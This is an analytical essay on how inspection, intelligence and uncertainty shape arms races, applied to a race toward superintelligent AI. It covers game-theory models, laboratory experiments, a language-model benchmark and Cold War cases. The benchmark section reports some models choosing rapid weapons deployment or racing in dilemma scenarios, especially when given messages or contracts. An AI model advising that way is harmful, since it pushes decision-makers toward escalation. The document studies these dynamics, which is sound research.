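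The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This doesn't show that the trade-off caused that share, because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and governments that dislike an agreement for other reasons can always cite secrecy. The missile sensor is the most encouraging evidence, since it shows that engineers can sometimes weaken the trade-off. A third party might do the same by reporting only whether a state complies, although the CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq shows why states might not trust one.

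### Is ASI like a missile or like a drone?

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe try to predict how severe the trade-off will be for a given technology from how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and the same access reveals more about other activities when the technology is widely integrated.

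Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies, some of them twice because they changed over time. States have usually managed to limit technologies with only one of the two problems. An enrichment plant, for instance, can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but nuclear facilities sit apart from most other military activity, so governments could tolerate intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe call the group of technologies with both problems the "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Of these, states have agreed to limits only on biotechnology, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no system of verification.

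Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone too, and conclude that efforts to control it face "insurmountable challenges". Inspectors cannot tell a military AI system from a civilian one without examining its inner workings, which might reveal secrets about many weapons and products. Their conclusion is an extrapolation, because AI was not among the 24 technologies. They excluded technologies that merely enable or improve weapons, which is how they describe AI.

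Katzke and Futerman accept it for AI in general but not for ASI. They expect an ASI project to be distinguishable from most civilian AI development because it would need the largest data centres. They also say that ASI is not integrated into the economy while nobody has built it. A state could keep the computers that train frontier systems away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors of one would learn little about the other. Because an ASI race is so dangerous, states should accept some loss of secrets to avoid it. The last row of the table supports this last point, because doubling what the agreement saves makes full access safe.

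Katzke and Futerman's claim about integration is weaker. A ban would require inspectors to examine the chips, staff and software that could build ASI, and companies use all of these to make commercial products. Checking that a training run stops short of ASI could mean looking at a company's most valuable trade secrets. Katzke and Futerman admit that an ASI project would be harder to distinguish if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power. How well outsiders could distinguish one today is a separate, empirical question.

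A technology's place in this scheme can also change. In 1964, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and looked quite different from space rockets, and the superpowers agreed to limits without inspections. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest creating such differences deliberately. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military AI to carry watermarks or run on distinct hardware. That would help control military uses of AI but do less to reveal a secret ASI project, whose managers would have no reason to label it.

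### Learning that the race is close

Even if inspections exposed no military secrets, they might show each side how far the other had got. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

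A large μ means that skill usually decides the race, and a small one means that cutting safety can. With two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

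Total ignorance is always safest. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If both capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts safety when the other team is close behind. As μ grows, two strong teams are still fairly often close together, but two weak ones become rare, so public knowledge is more dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". The last row shows an exception, where enmity is low and cutting safety matters a lot, so teams are better off knowing each other's capability.

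In this model the team with the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so the chance of winning rises smoothly with a state's lead, at a rate they call decisiveness. When capabilities are then made public, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut safety to win.

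Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In the main example, which has high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a lead worth a tenth of the full range of safety precautions gives a state about a 65% chance of winning. At lower levels, luck matters more and a state gains little by cutting safety, so public knowledge is safer. The danger is greatest when everybody knows that the race is close and thinks a small lead will settle it, which is how many advocates of racing to ASI describe the competition with China.

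Some of the historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate their results fit better than others. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it was in a close race, and the country hurried its own satellite programme. They also argue that the United States built missiles rapidly because it wrongly thought it was far behind the Soviet Union. But by 1961 the government knew that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000, so learning that it was far ahead evidently did not make it relax.

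In both models, everyone races and chooses only how carefully, so the information that does harm is evidence of capability, meaning how near a state is to the goal. Evidence of compliance, meaning whether a state has stopped, can help in a trust dilemma, because a state that learns its rival has stopped has less reason to race, however close the rival was. An inspection system could try to supply only evidence of compliance, as the missile sensor did by giving a yes-or-no answer.

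Inspectors who reported only whether each state was complying would be enough if the incentive to cheat were merely apparent. To deter a state with a real incentive, the others also have to know how long they have to respond, which depends on how advanced the cheater's programme is. An agreement that relies on deterrence therefore has to reveal some of the information that Armstrong and colleagues warn about.

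Knowing a rival's position may be safer when teams interact repeatedly. Armstrong and colleagues let teams choose once, so this knowledge can only affect how hard they compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, and visibility helps keep both slow. The danger is greater if an agreement collapses after years of inspection, because both sides would begin the new race knowing exactly how close it was.

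### When intelligence prompts an attack

A state that discovers a rival's project can attack instead of building its own. In *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012), two states bargain while a new military technology spreads. Each has some chance of acquiring it in every round, which would shift the balance of power. If bargaining cannot prevent the shift, a state may attack first, because its rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit the new weapon later. War is more likely if the shift is likely to happen and would be large and lasting.

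Bas and Coe say these decisions depend on what states expect, which may be wrong. A state may attack to prevent a shift in power that would never have happened, or do nothing because it fails to foresee a real one. In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note that began "Get plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand—drop one on Stalin". But he did not attack the Soviet Union before it tested its own bomb in 1949. Bas and Coe think one reason was that American officials expected the Soviet programme to take much longer. Other historians emphasise that the United States was unprepared for war or had moral objections to starting one. If Bas and Coe are right, better intelligence about Soviet progress would have made war more likely.

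A later model by the same authors, which Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise, concerns a strong state that receives imperfect intelligence about a weaker state's programme. The programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its existence does. Learning that a rival has a project may therefore be less dangerous than learning that it is nearly finished. This favours monitoring that finds projects early, when a government still has time to protest, negotiate or impose sanctions. False alarms also do more harm if governments respond with attacks, because the country attacked has kept its word.

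In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of attack can keep the peace, because any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals would begin with espionage and covert interference, and could move on to open cyberattacks and eventually strikes on data centres. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds.

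A state that thinks a race would be catastrophic may not dare to carry out the usual threat of resuming one, but it might still be willing to sabotage another state's project. Sabotage punishes a cheater less, though. In Gan's main example, where the threat is a race, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating. If sabotage returned both countries to the pause and the cheater lost only what it had spent on its project, its payoff would be 1.9 instead of the 1.0 it would get from a race. Deterrence would then require a 54% chance of being found and stopped. If only four in five attempts at sabotage succeeded, the chance of discovery alone would have to be 67%.

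MAIM also needs more from detection than a treaty based on reassurance would. Rivals must know that a project exists, where it is, and whether it is dangerous enough to justify an attack, all while there is still time to act. Hendrycks and colleagues are especially worried about AI systems that do AI research and rapidly improve their successors, which might also be the hardest activity to detect. A data centre doing this may look much the same from outside as one serving customers, and a decisive lead could follow soon after the first signs.

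A state that expects sabotage also has reasons to make itself harder to observe. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists hiding facilities, hardening them and making them more resilient as ways to avert attacks on AGI projects. Each could discourage an attack but also weaken MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that such projects are already vulnerable, since they depend on large buildings, scarce chips and many people whom spies can approach. A bunker for a data centre would take time to build, so rivals might notice it early. But they would then have to decide whether to attack it during construction, well before anyone had broken a rule about ASI.

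Critics also worry about escalation. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, shares Katzke and Futerman's fear that a state expecting to lose its nuclear deterrent would strike first. Mueller points out that victims may not be able to tell who was behind a cyberattack or sabotage. A state can use that uncertainty to sabotage a rival without provoking retaliation, but an ordinary malfunction might also look like an attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear power over computing. If they are right, the threat of attack would not deter anybody.

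Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a general war. They also propose building data centres far from cities and distinguishing destabilising projects from ordinary uses of AI. Rivals would accept more transparency, including inspections by AI systems that could check a project without revealing its secrets to people. These measures would reduce the risk of a misunderstanding, but they do not settle what a government should do if it has ambiguous evidence and little time, which is when the pressure to attack would be greatest.

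The inspections also bring back the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because an inspector needs a reliable list of a country's data centres and an attacker would want the same list. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that mutual vulnerability keeps both sides restrained. But a state that doubts its rival's motives could refuse inspection because of the list, and its rival could take the refusal as evidence of a secret project.

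## Experiments and exercises: what players do when they cannot see their rival's choice

Economists test the behaviour that the models assume by having volunteers, usually students, play the same games for small sums of money.

### Trust dilemmas in the laboratory

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, had 70 Brown University students play 16 trust dilemmas at once. The students made a choice in every game for 15 rounds, with a new anonymous partner each round, and earned money for one randomly chosen game. The screen labelled the options "1" and "2", so nothing suggested arms or races. Each player always got 90 points if both held back (R) and 60 if both raced (P). The payoffs for racing alone (T) and holding back alone (S) varied between games, and so did the critical belief (q*), which is how confident a player must be that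 the other will hold back for holding back to be the better choice. The table gives seven of the games.

| T | S | q* | Held back in round 1 | Held back in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 65 | 40 | 44% | 73% | 84% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 20 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

Students held back less often when restraint required more trust, and this effect grew with experience. Across all 16 games, the share who held back fell from 61% in the first round to 51% in the last. The first round, where the amount of trust required mattered less, is the better comparison for a decision that states make only once.

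The payoffs that ASI might change had large effects on restraint. With S at 30, cutting T from 85 to 25 raised restraint in the last round from 21% to 96%. This supports Katzke and Futerman's view that a state will find restraint easier if it thinks building ASI would be dangerous even without a competitor. With T at 65, raising S from 10 to 40 increased restraint from 10% to 84%. Early warning of a rival's project also raises S, so it might increase restraint too.

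The critical belief is still a poor predictor of what any particular group will do. In a game with a q* of 43%, more than 90% of the students in one session came to hold back, but fewer than 20% did in another. Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 participants. In games with a q* between 50% and 90%, the share holding back by the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90%. The setting matters too. When other students played the 62% game by itself, the share holding back rose to a high level with experience instead of falling to 20%.

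### What promises add

Letting players talk first often helps, but how much may depend on whether the other player's choice affects what a racer earns. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), 160 volunteers in Manchester each played one of two trust dilemmas for ten rounds, with a different opponent each round. In half the sessions, both players first announced their intended choices but were free to change them. In one game, a player who raced earned the same whatever the opponent did (T = P). In the other, a racer earned more if the opponent held back (T > P). The critical beliefs were similar, at 80% and 88%.

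| Outcome | T = P, no messages | T = P, messages | T > P, no messages | T > P, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2% | 70% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| One races, the other holds back | 30% | 13.5% | 27% | 47% |

Players promised restraint about equally often in the two games. When both had promised it, more than 96% kept their word in the first game, but fewer than half did in the second. The game theorist Robert Aumann had predicted this difference. If T is greater than P, a player who plans to race also wants the other to hold back, so a promise of restraint is no evidence of the speaker's plans.

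The second game more closely matches a race to ASI, because Katzke and Futerman, like advocates of racing, put T above P. In that game, messages made mutual restraint more common, but they also led many more players to hold back against a rival who raced. Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms races also predicts both averted races and betrayals.

Communication has helped more in other experiments. Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, review four in which only one player sent a message, and find that pairs reached the better equilibrium between 52% and 86% of the time. The 86% comes from an experiment by Gary Charness that tested Aumann's argument. When both players sent messages, the rate was 91% in one experiment and 34% in another. Promises can evidently work even when players give up nothing to make them, but they don't work reliably enough to replace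 evidence of what the other side is doing.

### Repeated games with unreliable reports

Players who have learned to cooperate do not necessarily keep cooperating in a game with a real incentive to cheat. In *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, Duffy and Fehr (2014) found that groups that had learned to cooperate in a repeated trust dilemma did not continue to do so in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, although cooperation could have lasted there too. If a government came to think ASI was safer than it had feared, the trust built up under an agreement might not keep it from cheating.

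Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on each player responding to what the other did, so accurate reports of those choices ought to matter. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) tested this with 206 participants in New York in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*. On average, defecting against a cooperator (T) earned 50.2 points, mutual cooperation (R) 42.2, mutual defection (P) 19.8 and cooperating against a defector (S) 11.8. Each pairing had a 10% chance of ending after every round, so pairings averaged about ten rounds.

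One group saw exactly what their partners had done. The other two groups received reports that were wrong 10% of the time, so a player who held back sometimes appeared to have cheated, and a cheater sometimes appeared to have held back. In the public-report group, both players saw both reports, while in the private-report group, each saw only the report about their partner. The table shows the share of choices that were cooperative in the last four pairings, by which time the players had experience.

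| What players saw | First round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's actual choice | 65% | 46% |
| Public reports, 10% wrong | 73% | 58% |
| Private reports, 10% wrong | 61% | 46% |

Unreliable reports did not reduce cooperation, and over all rounds players cooperated significantly more with public reports than with perfect information. Players who saw every move cooperated less than half the time. This is surprising because, in theory, cooperation can last in this game if the chance of another round is at least 26%, and here it was 90%. Reliable detection makes lasting cooperation possible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but each player still has to trust the other to start cooperating and continue.

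The players coped with errors by being slow to punish. If both had instead used a grim trigger with public reports, cooperating until the first bad report and cheating forever after, there would have been a 19% chance each round of a false accusation against one of them, even if neither had cheated. They would have gained only about 37% as much from cooperating as they would without errors. Aoyagi and colleagues estimate that the most common cooperative strategies under unreliable reports all allowed at least one bad report before punishing, while those under perfect information did not.

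This tolerance does little harm when a betrayal takes away about 30 points and another round is probably coming. But a government that ignored one correct report of a secret ASI project might not get a second chance. It could safely wait for confirmation only if it would still have enough time to respond afterward.

Larger errors probably reduce cooperation more. Aoyagi and colleagues cite two experiments that suggest this. In the first, an earlier study by two of the same researchers, cooperation fell steadily as the errors in a public signal grew. In the second, by Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama, players with less accurate private reports cooperated less and paid less attention to the reports. *Private Monitoring Revisited* adds that public reports produce more cooperation than private ones only when cooperation is costly and its benefits are small. If the same holds for governments,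 sharing their monitoring results, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky recommend, would help most when an agreement is barely worth keeping.

These experiments varied how accurate the reports were but not when they arrived, since players learned something after every round. They therefore do not test Fudenberg and Koh's result that a lag in seeing a rival's progress can end restraint.

### An arms race with nothing to win

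The closest laboratory equivalent to racing out of fear is a game in which neither arming nor attacking earns money. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, had 228 students in Australia play one in pairs. Over 12 rounds, each player earned money from simple gambles and could buy one rocket a round for one Australian dollar. The player with more rockets could pay $1.50 to strike, which destroyed all the victim's past earnings and 90% of future ones. If they had the same number, a strike ruined both players, and a strike by the player with fewer ruined only the striker. After the last purchase, players had one more chance to strike.

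A player who cared only about money, and knew the other did too, would never buy a rocket. The incentive to arm was therefore only apparent, apart from any taste for hurting people. Abbink and colleagues ran four versions:

| Version | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets, out of $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sees the other's rockets | 29 | 13 (45%) | $7.22 |
| Rockets are hidden | 29 | 3 (10%) | $7.60 |
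| Visible, one starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 21 (70%) | $2.43 |
| Same, but the two can also trade | 26 | 7 (27%) | $3.27 |

Hiding the rockets prevented most strikes but had almost no effect on average spending. When the rockets were hidden, one player was ahead at some point in 16 pairs, but the players who were ahead didn't know it, and none of them struck. When the rockets were visible, one player got ahead in 17 pairs, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike. Nine of the strikes came as soon as someone was a rocket ahead. This supports the warning that intelligence about capabilities can prompt an attack.

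Visibility did not lead to restraint either. None of the 29 pairs who could see each other's rockets stayed unarmed for the whole game, and in 12 pairs both players bought a rocket every round. One likely reason is that warnings came too late. Players first saw a rival's new rocket in the round after its purchase, when it was already usable. The rival could strike in that round, before any new purchase by the other player took effect, so a player who waited for evidence of arming could be ruined before answering it. The pairs also had no agreement and no way to make one.

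When one player started ahead, 15 of the 21 strikes happened when the players were only half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. This fits the models in which rivals who know they are close take the greatest risks. A large lead could still be dangerous in a race to ASI, because a state might gain a great deal from ASI, whereas a leader in this game gained nothing from using its power.

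Both sides may hold back more if they expect a fight to be more destructive. In *The Costs of Conflict*, subjects armed and then chose between cooperation and conflict over repeated rounds. They cooperated nearly a third more when the destruction from conflict grew with the size of the arsenals than when it was fixed.

### From the laboratory to role-play

In a survey of conflict experiments, Abbink acknowledges that an artificial environment may make results less applicable outside it. This problem is especially serious for ASI, because no laboratory can make a player fear for a country's survival. The students in the rocket game earned about 31 Australian dollars on average, and a ruined player lost an evening's earnings. Volunteers also usually play many rounds, learn from their mistakes and meet new partners, whereas a decision to build ASI may be final. The computer told players exactly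 how reliable its information was, but real intelligence services have to find hidden facilities, judge whether a source is lying and argue with one another about what the evidence means. It is unclear whether these differences would make racing more or less likely. Higher stakes could make leaders more careful, but a frightened leader may think racing is safer.

Role-playing exercises are less controlled than laboratory experiments but more realistic. In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the development of AI, participants act as the leaders of states and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on several years of running the game. The players came mostly from the United States and Europe, and many were much more comfortable playing Western leaders than playing China or Chinese AI firms. Players' confidence in a role did not reliably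 indicate how accurately they played it, and even Americans had trouble switching between presidents of different parties.

Role-playing exercises are weak evidence about the most important unknown in the ASI debate, which is what each government expects the other to do. When a European plays Beijing, their choices show what they think Beijing would do. If Western players are wrong about China, an exercise can make their mistake look convincing. Later participants also knew more about AI risk than earlier ones, which tended to focus play on the harder problems of racing and coordination, so games from different years are not repetitions of one experiment.

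A role-play also cannot show how likely cheating is to be detected, because the organisers decide what spies or inspectors discover. It can show how people react to a report of cheating. The players have no fixed payoffs either, so if a team races, an observer cannot easily tell whether it wanted to win or distrusted the other team unless the players explain their reasons honestly.

### Language models as players

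Researchers can put a language model through thousands of games cheaply. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 317 trust dilemmas. In one scenario, a defence minister must choose between a verifiable limit on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit. Each model played against itself, and a run counted as a success if the pair reached the best joint outcome, which in prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas is mutual restraint.

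| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

These results show how models respond to games described in a prompt, and are not evidence of how governments act. Five of the 15 models restrained themselves more often in the prisoner's dilemma, where cheating raises a player's payoff, than in the trust dilemma, where it doesn't. A player that cared only about its own payoffs would do the opposite. Playing against a copy also makes coordination easier, and the average success rate was six points lower when different models played each other. The models are older than the strongest ones now in use. GPT-5.1 both wrote the scenarios and checked them, although two people agreed on which game was being described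 in 26 of 30 sampled scenarios.

The wording of the prompt changed the models' answers. Adding numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken stories lowered the success rate by 10.6 points on average. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the models chose to race about 91% of the time. An official who asked a model about an arms agreement might therefore get different advice depending on whether the question mentioned game theory.

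Cobben and colleagues also tried to improve outcomes in six of the models. The most effective addition was a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side, which raised the success rate across all the games by 31 points. The mediator did not inspect the players, so this is not evidence about verification.

Messages and binding contracts backfired in Chicken, the game in which T > R > S > P. A player wants to race if the other holds back but would rather give way than have both race. Gan's dangerous scenario is a game of Chicken if a lone cheater's risk is low. Both models raced in 6% of these games without messages or contracts, 26% with messages and 38% with contracts, because models that expected the other side to give way often raced.

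## The historical record: imagined races, hidden violations and verified treaties

Governments have faced the same kind of uncertainty as players in laboratory games, but with real weapons. Some of their archives have since opened, so historians can compare what a government feared with what its rival was doing.

### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project was at first a race against a programme that barely existed. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of atomic research at the University of Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones were due. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Compton had no access to intelligence about German work. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as American ones and had seen the same possibilities.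 The Germans had seen them, but judged a bomb too difficult and thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. Just as the United States moved from research to production, they stopped treating a bomb as a priority and continued with a small research programme on reactors.

The Allies learned gradually that the German bomb programme was going nowhere. British intelligence had concluded this by the end of 1943, since it could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and saw no industrial effort on the necessary scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while reports that Germany had enough raw material remained unexplained. He didn't know how likely the Allies' agents were to have noticed a real project, so he could not tell how much weight to give their failure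 to find one. As the Manhattan Project grew, the Americans could see how big a bomb programme had to be, and so how unlikely they were to have missed a German one.

In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe, captured documents in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from the team's findings that Germany had no bomb and would not have one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have remained unsure until the following spring, when the Allies had seized the German laboratories and their staff.

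None of this slowed the American project, which tested its first bomb in July 1945, eight months after the Strasbourg discovery. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos in December 1944, was the only scientist to leave because the German threat had gone. According to Makhijani, he was not allowed to discuss his reasons with colleagues. The CERN Courier notes that few others in the laboratory questioned whether to continue.

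In 1942 the American incentive to build was mostly apparent, because many of the scientists wanted a bomb chiefly out of fear that Hitler might get one. By late 1944 the United States had already paid for most of the work, the weapon was nearly ready, and there was another enemy to use it on. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, had told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if the target were Japan. While the project was running, the payoff from building alone (T) had risen above the payoff from mutual restraint (R), so evidence of German restraint no longer gave anyone in charge a reason to stop. The case is an imperfect test because the two countries were at war and had no agreement to hold back. It suggests that reassurance has to come early, but it doesn't show whether earlier reassurance would have worked.

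Poor information frightened the Allies into racing but left the Germans complacent. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) recounts that ten German physicists interned in an English manor house were astonished by the news from Hiroshima, because they had believed themselves far ahead of the Allies.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and two months later it launched Sputnik. American analysts came to expect several hundred Soviet missiles by 1961, compared with a few dozen American ones. They feared that a surprise attack could then destroy most American bombers before they took off. In an internal history, the CIA (1975) traced the four-year dispute over these forecasts to "an information gap of major proportions".

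The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did his best to keep Americans believing in the missile gap. At the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a panel discussion in 2011, the historian Tim Naftali drew on Soviet records to argue that Khrushchev decided in late 1959 to cut conventional forces, wait for better missiles and bluff in the meantime. He feared that the United States would exploit his weakness if it knew. He had unusually good information about American beliefs because a US Army colonel who worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff was selling him the intelligence estimates. Inspection would have reassured Washington by exposing his shortage of missiles. In 1955 he had rejected President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal, which would have let each country photograph the other from the air.

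American satellites eventually provided the evidence without his consent. The first successful spy satellite flew in August 1960, but Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that definitive proof came only from a mission in late 1961. Until then, nobody could rule out missiles in unphotographed parts of Siberia. In June 1961 the intelligence agencies put the number of Soviet launchers at 50 to 100, with individual guesses ranging from "a few" to 125. In September they cut the figure to between 10 and 25 in a new *National Intelligence Estimate*, which the State Department has since published.

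The September estimate also shows how much analysts have to learn before pictures are useful. Launch sites in the field looked much like those at the Soviet test range, so analysts now knew what to search for. Many suspected sites turned out to be empty, and two of the five confirmed or possible missile complexes were in places they had not suspected. The upper figure of 25 allowed for sites they might still have missed. Air Force intelligence dissented and kept its figure at about 50, rising to 250 by mid-1963. The other agencies expected 75 to 125 by then. According to later State Department records, the Soviet Union had 105 to 120 by October 1963. Historians now think the real number in 1961 was four, a figure that never appeared in a national intelligence estimate.

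The discovery changed policy, but less than one might expect. In November 1961, General Taylor told President Kennedy in a memorandum that most of the president's advisers thought the missile forces planned in the next defence budget were larger than military needs could justify, especially given the new intelligence. They also wondered whether a further build-up would provoke a Soviet one. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, proposed buying 100 more standard Minuteman missiles on top of the 600 already on order, while the Air Force wanted another 600. So the build-up slowed but did not stop, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen.

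Two obstacles remained after the intelligence was clear. One was domestic: the same advisers warned that the public now believed safety required ever more missiles, and Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. The other was that satellites could count existing missiles but not those the Soviet Union might decide to build. Kennedy asked McNamara why the country had to buy so many and, in Naftali's account, the answer was that a major Soviet programme begun tomorrow might leave it behind in four years. A government that reasons this way needs assurance that it would see a new programme in time, which a low count today does not provide.

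Khrushchev reacted worse when the US deputy defence secretary announced publicly in October 1961 that the United States was ahead. Naftali thinks that Khrushchev, whose bluff had failed, tried to deter the Americans by putting pressure on them all over the world, and that this led to the Cuban missile crisis. Historians give other reasons too, including his wish to protect Cuba. But the episode suggests that a state may become more dangerous when its rivals discover how weak it is.

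### A convention without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A state that suspects a violation can consult the other members or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and within about two years set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that helped turn anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. By the late 1980s the whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

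Outsiders had a strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the matter in 1980. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible. The scale of the programme became clear only in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, nearly two decades after it began.

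The Soviet Union may have cheated because it thought the United States was cheating. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement. They knew that the Americans had destroyed weapons and dismissed researchers, but thought this was cover for a programme that had become more secret. According to Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, American intelligence had encouraged this belief by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports that the work was continuing, apparently so that the Soviet Union would waste money trying to match it.

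This is fairly good evidence that people inside the programme were suspicious, but much weaker evidence that suspicion caused the programme. Alibek is one witness, writing after he had changed sides, and people who break a treaty have a motive to believe that everyone else is breaking it too. It is much less clear what the Soviet leadership thought when it approved the expansion. Alibek toured American sites in December 1991, during an exchange of visits, and came away convinced that the United States had no weapons programme. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted a report that said there was one, so at least some of them probably had a real incentive to cheat. Yeltsin did order an end to the work the following spring, but Western pressure and the collapse of the Soviet economy explain that at least as well as any reassurance does.

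The United States did not restart its biological weapons programme after Sverdlovsk, or after Pasechnik's defection, because its leaders thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. They preferred holding back alone (S) to having both sides build the weapons (P), so they did not need to detect cheating to hold back. This preference also meant that the Soviet Union had little to fear from discovery except embarrassment.

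### Counting missiles

The agreements that worked best were about missiles, which are large, expensive and hard to mistake for anything else. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations, and inspectors visited the sites to check the list. Inspectors from each side then watched the other destroy its missiles, 2,692 in all by mid-1991. For another ten years they could visit declared sites at short notice, and each side kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile plants.

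A total ban made verification easier, since a single banned missile was proof of a violation. START I, signed in 1991, let each country keep thousands of long-range warheads, so inspectors had to count them. They chose missiles at short notice and looked at the front ends, where covers hid the design of the warheads but not their number. Its successor, New START, used similar methods. Inspectors made 328 visits under it before the pandemic interrupted inspections in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

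American officials never promised to find every violation. Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States would discover any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. This standard depends on the detection probability, the response window, and how much cheating it would take to matter.

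That question does a lot of work. Suppose that each hidden missile has a 2% chance of discovery in a year, independently of the others. One hidden missile would probably stay hidden for decades. If a state needed 50 to gain anything, the chance that inspectors would find at least one in the first year is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, and over three years it is about 95%. A detector that is nearly useless against a token violation can thus be very good against one that matters. (The chances would not really be independent, because a state that can hide one missile well can probably hide several in the same way.)

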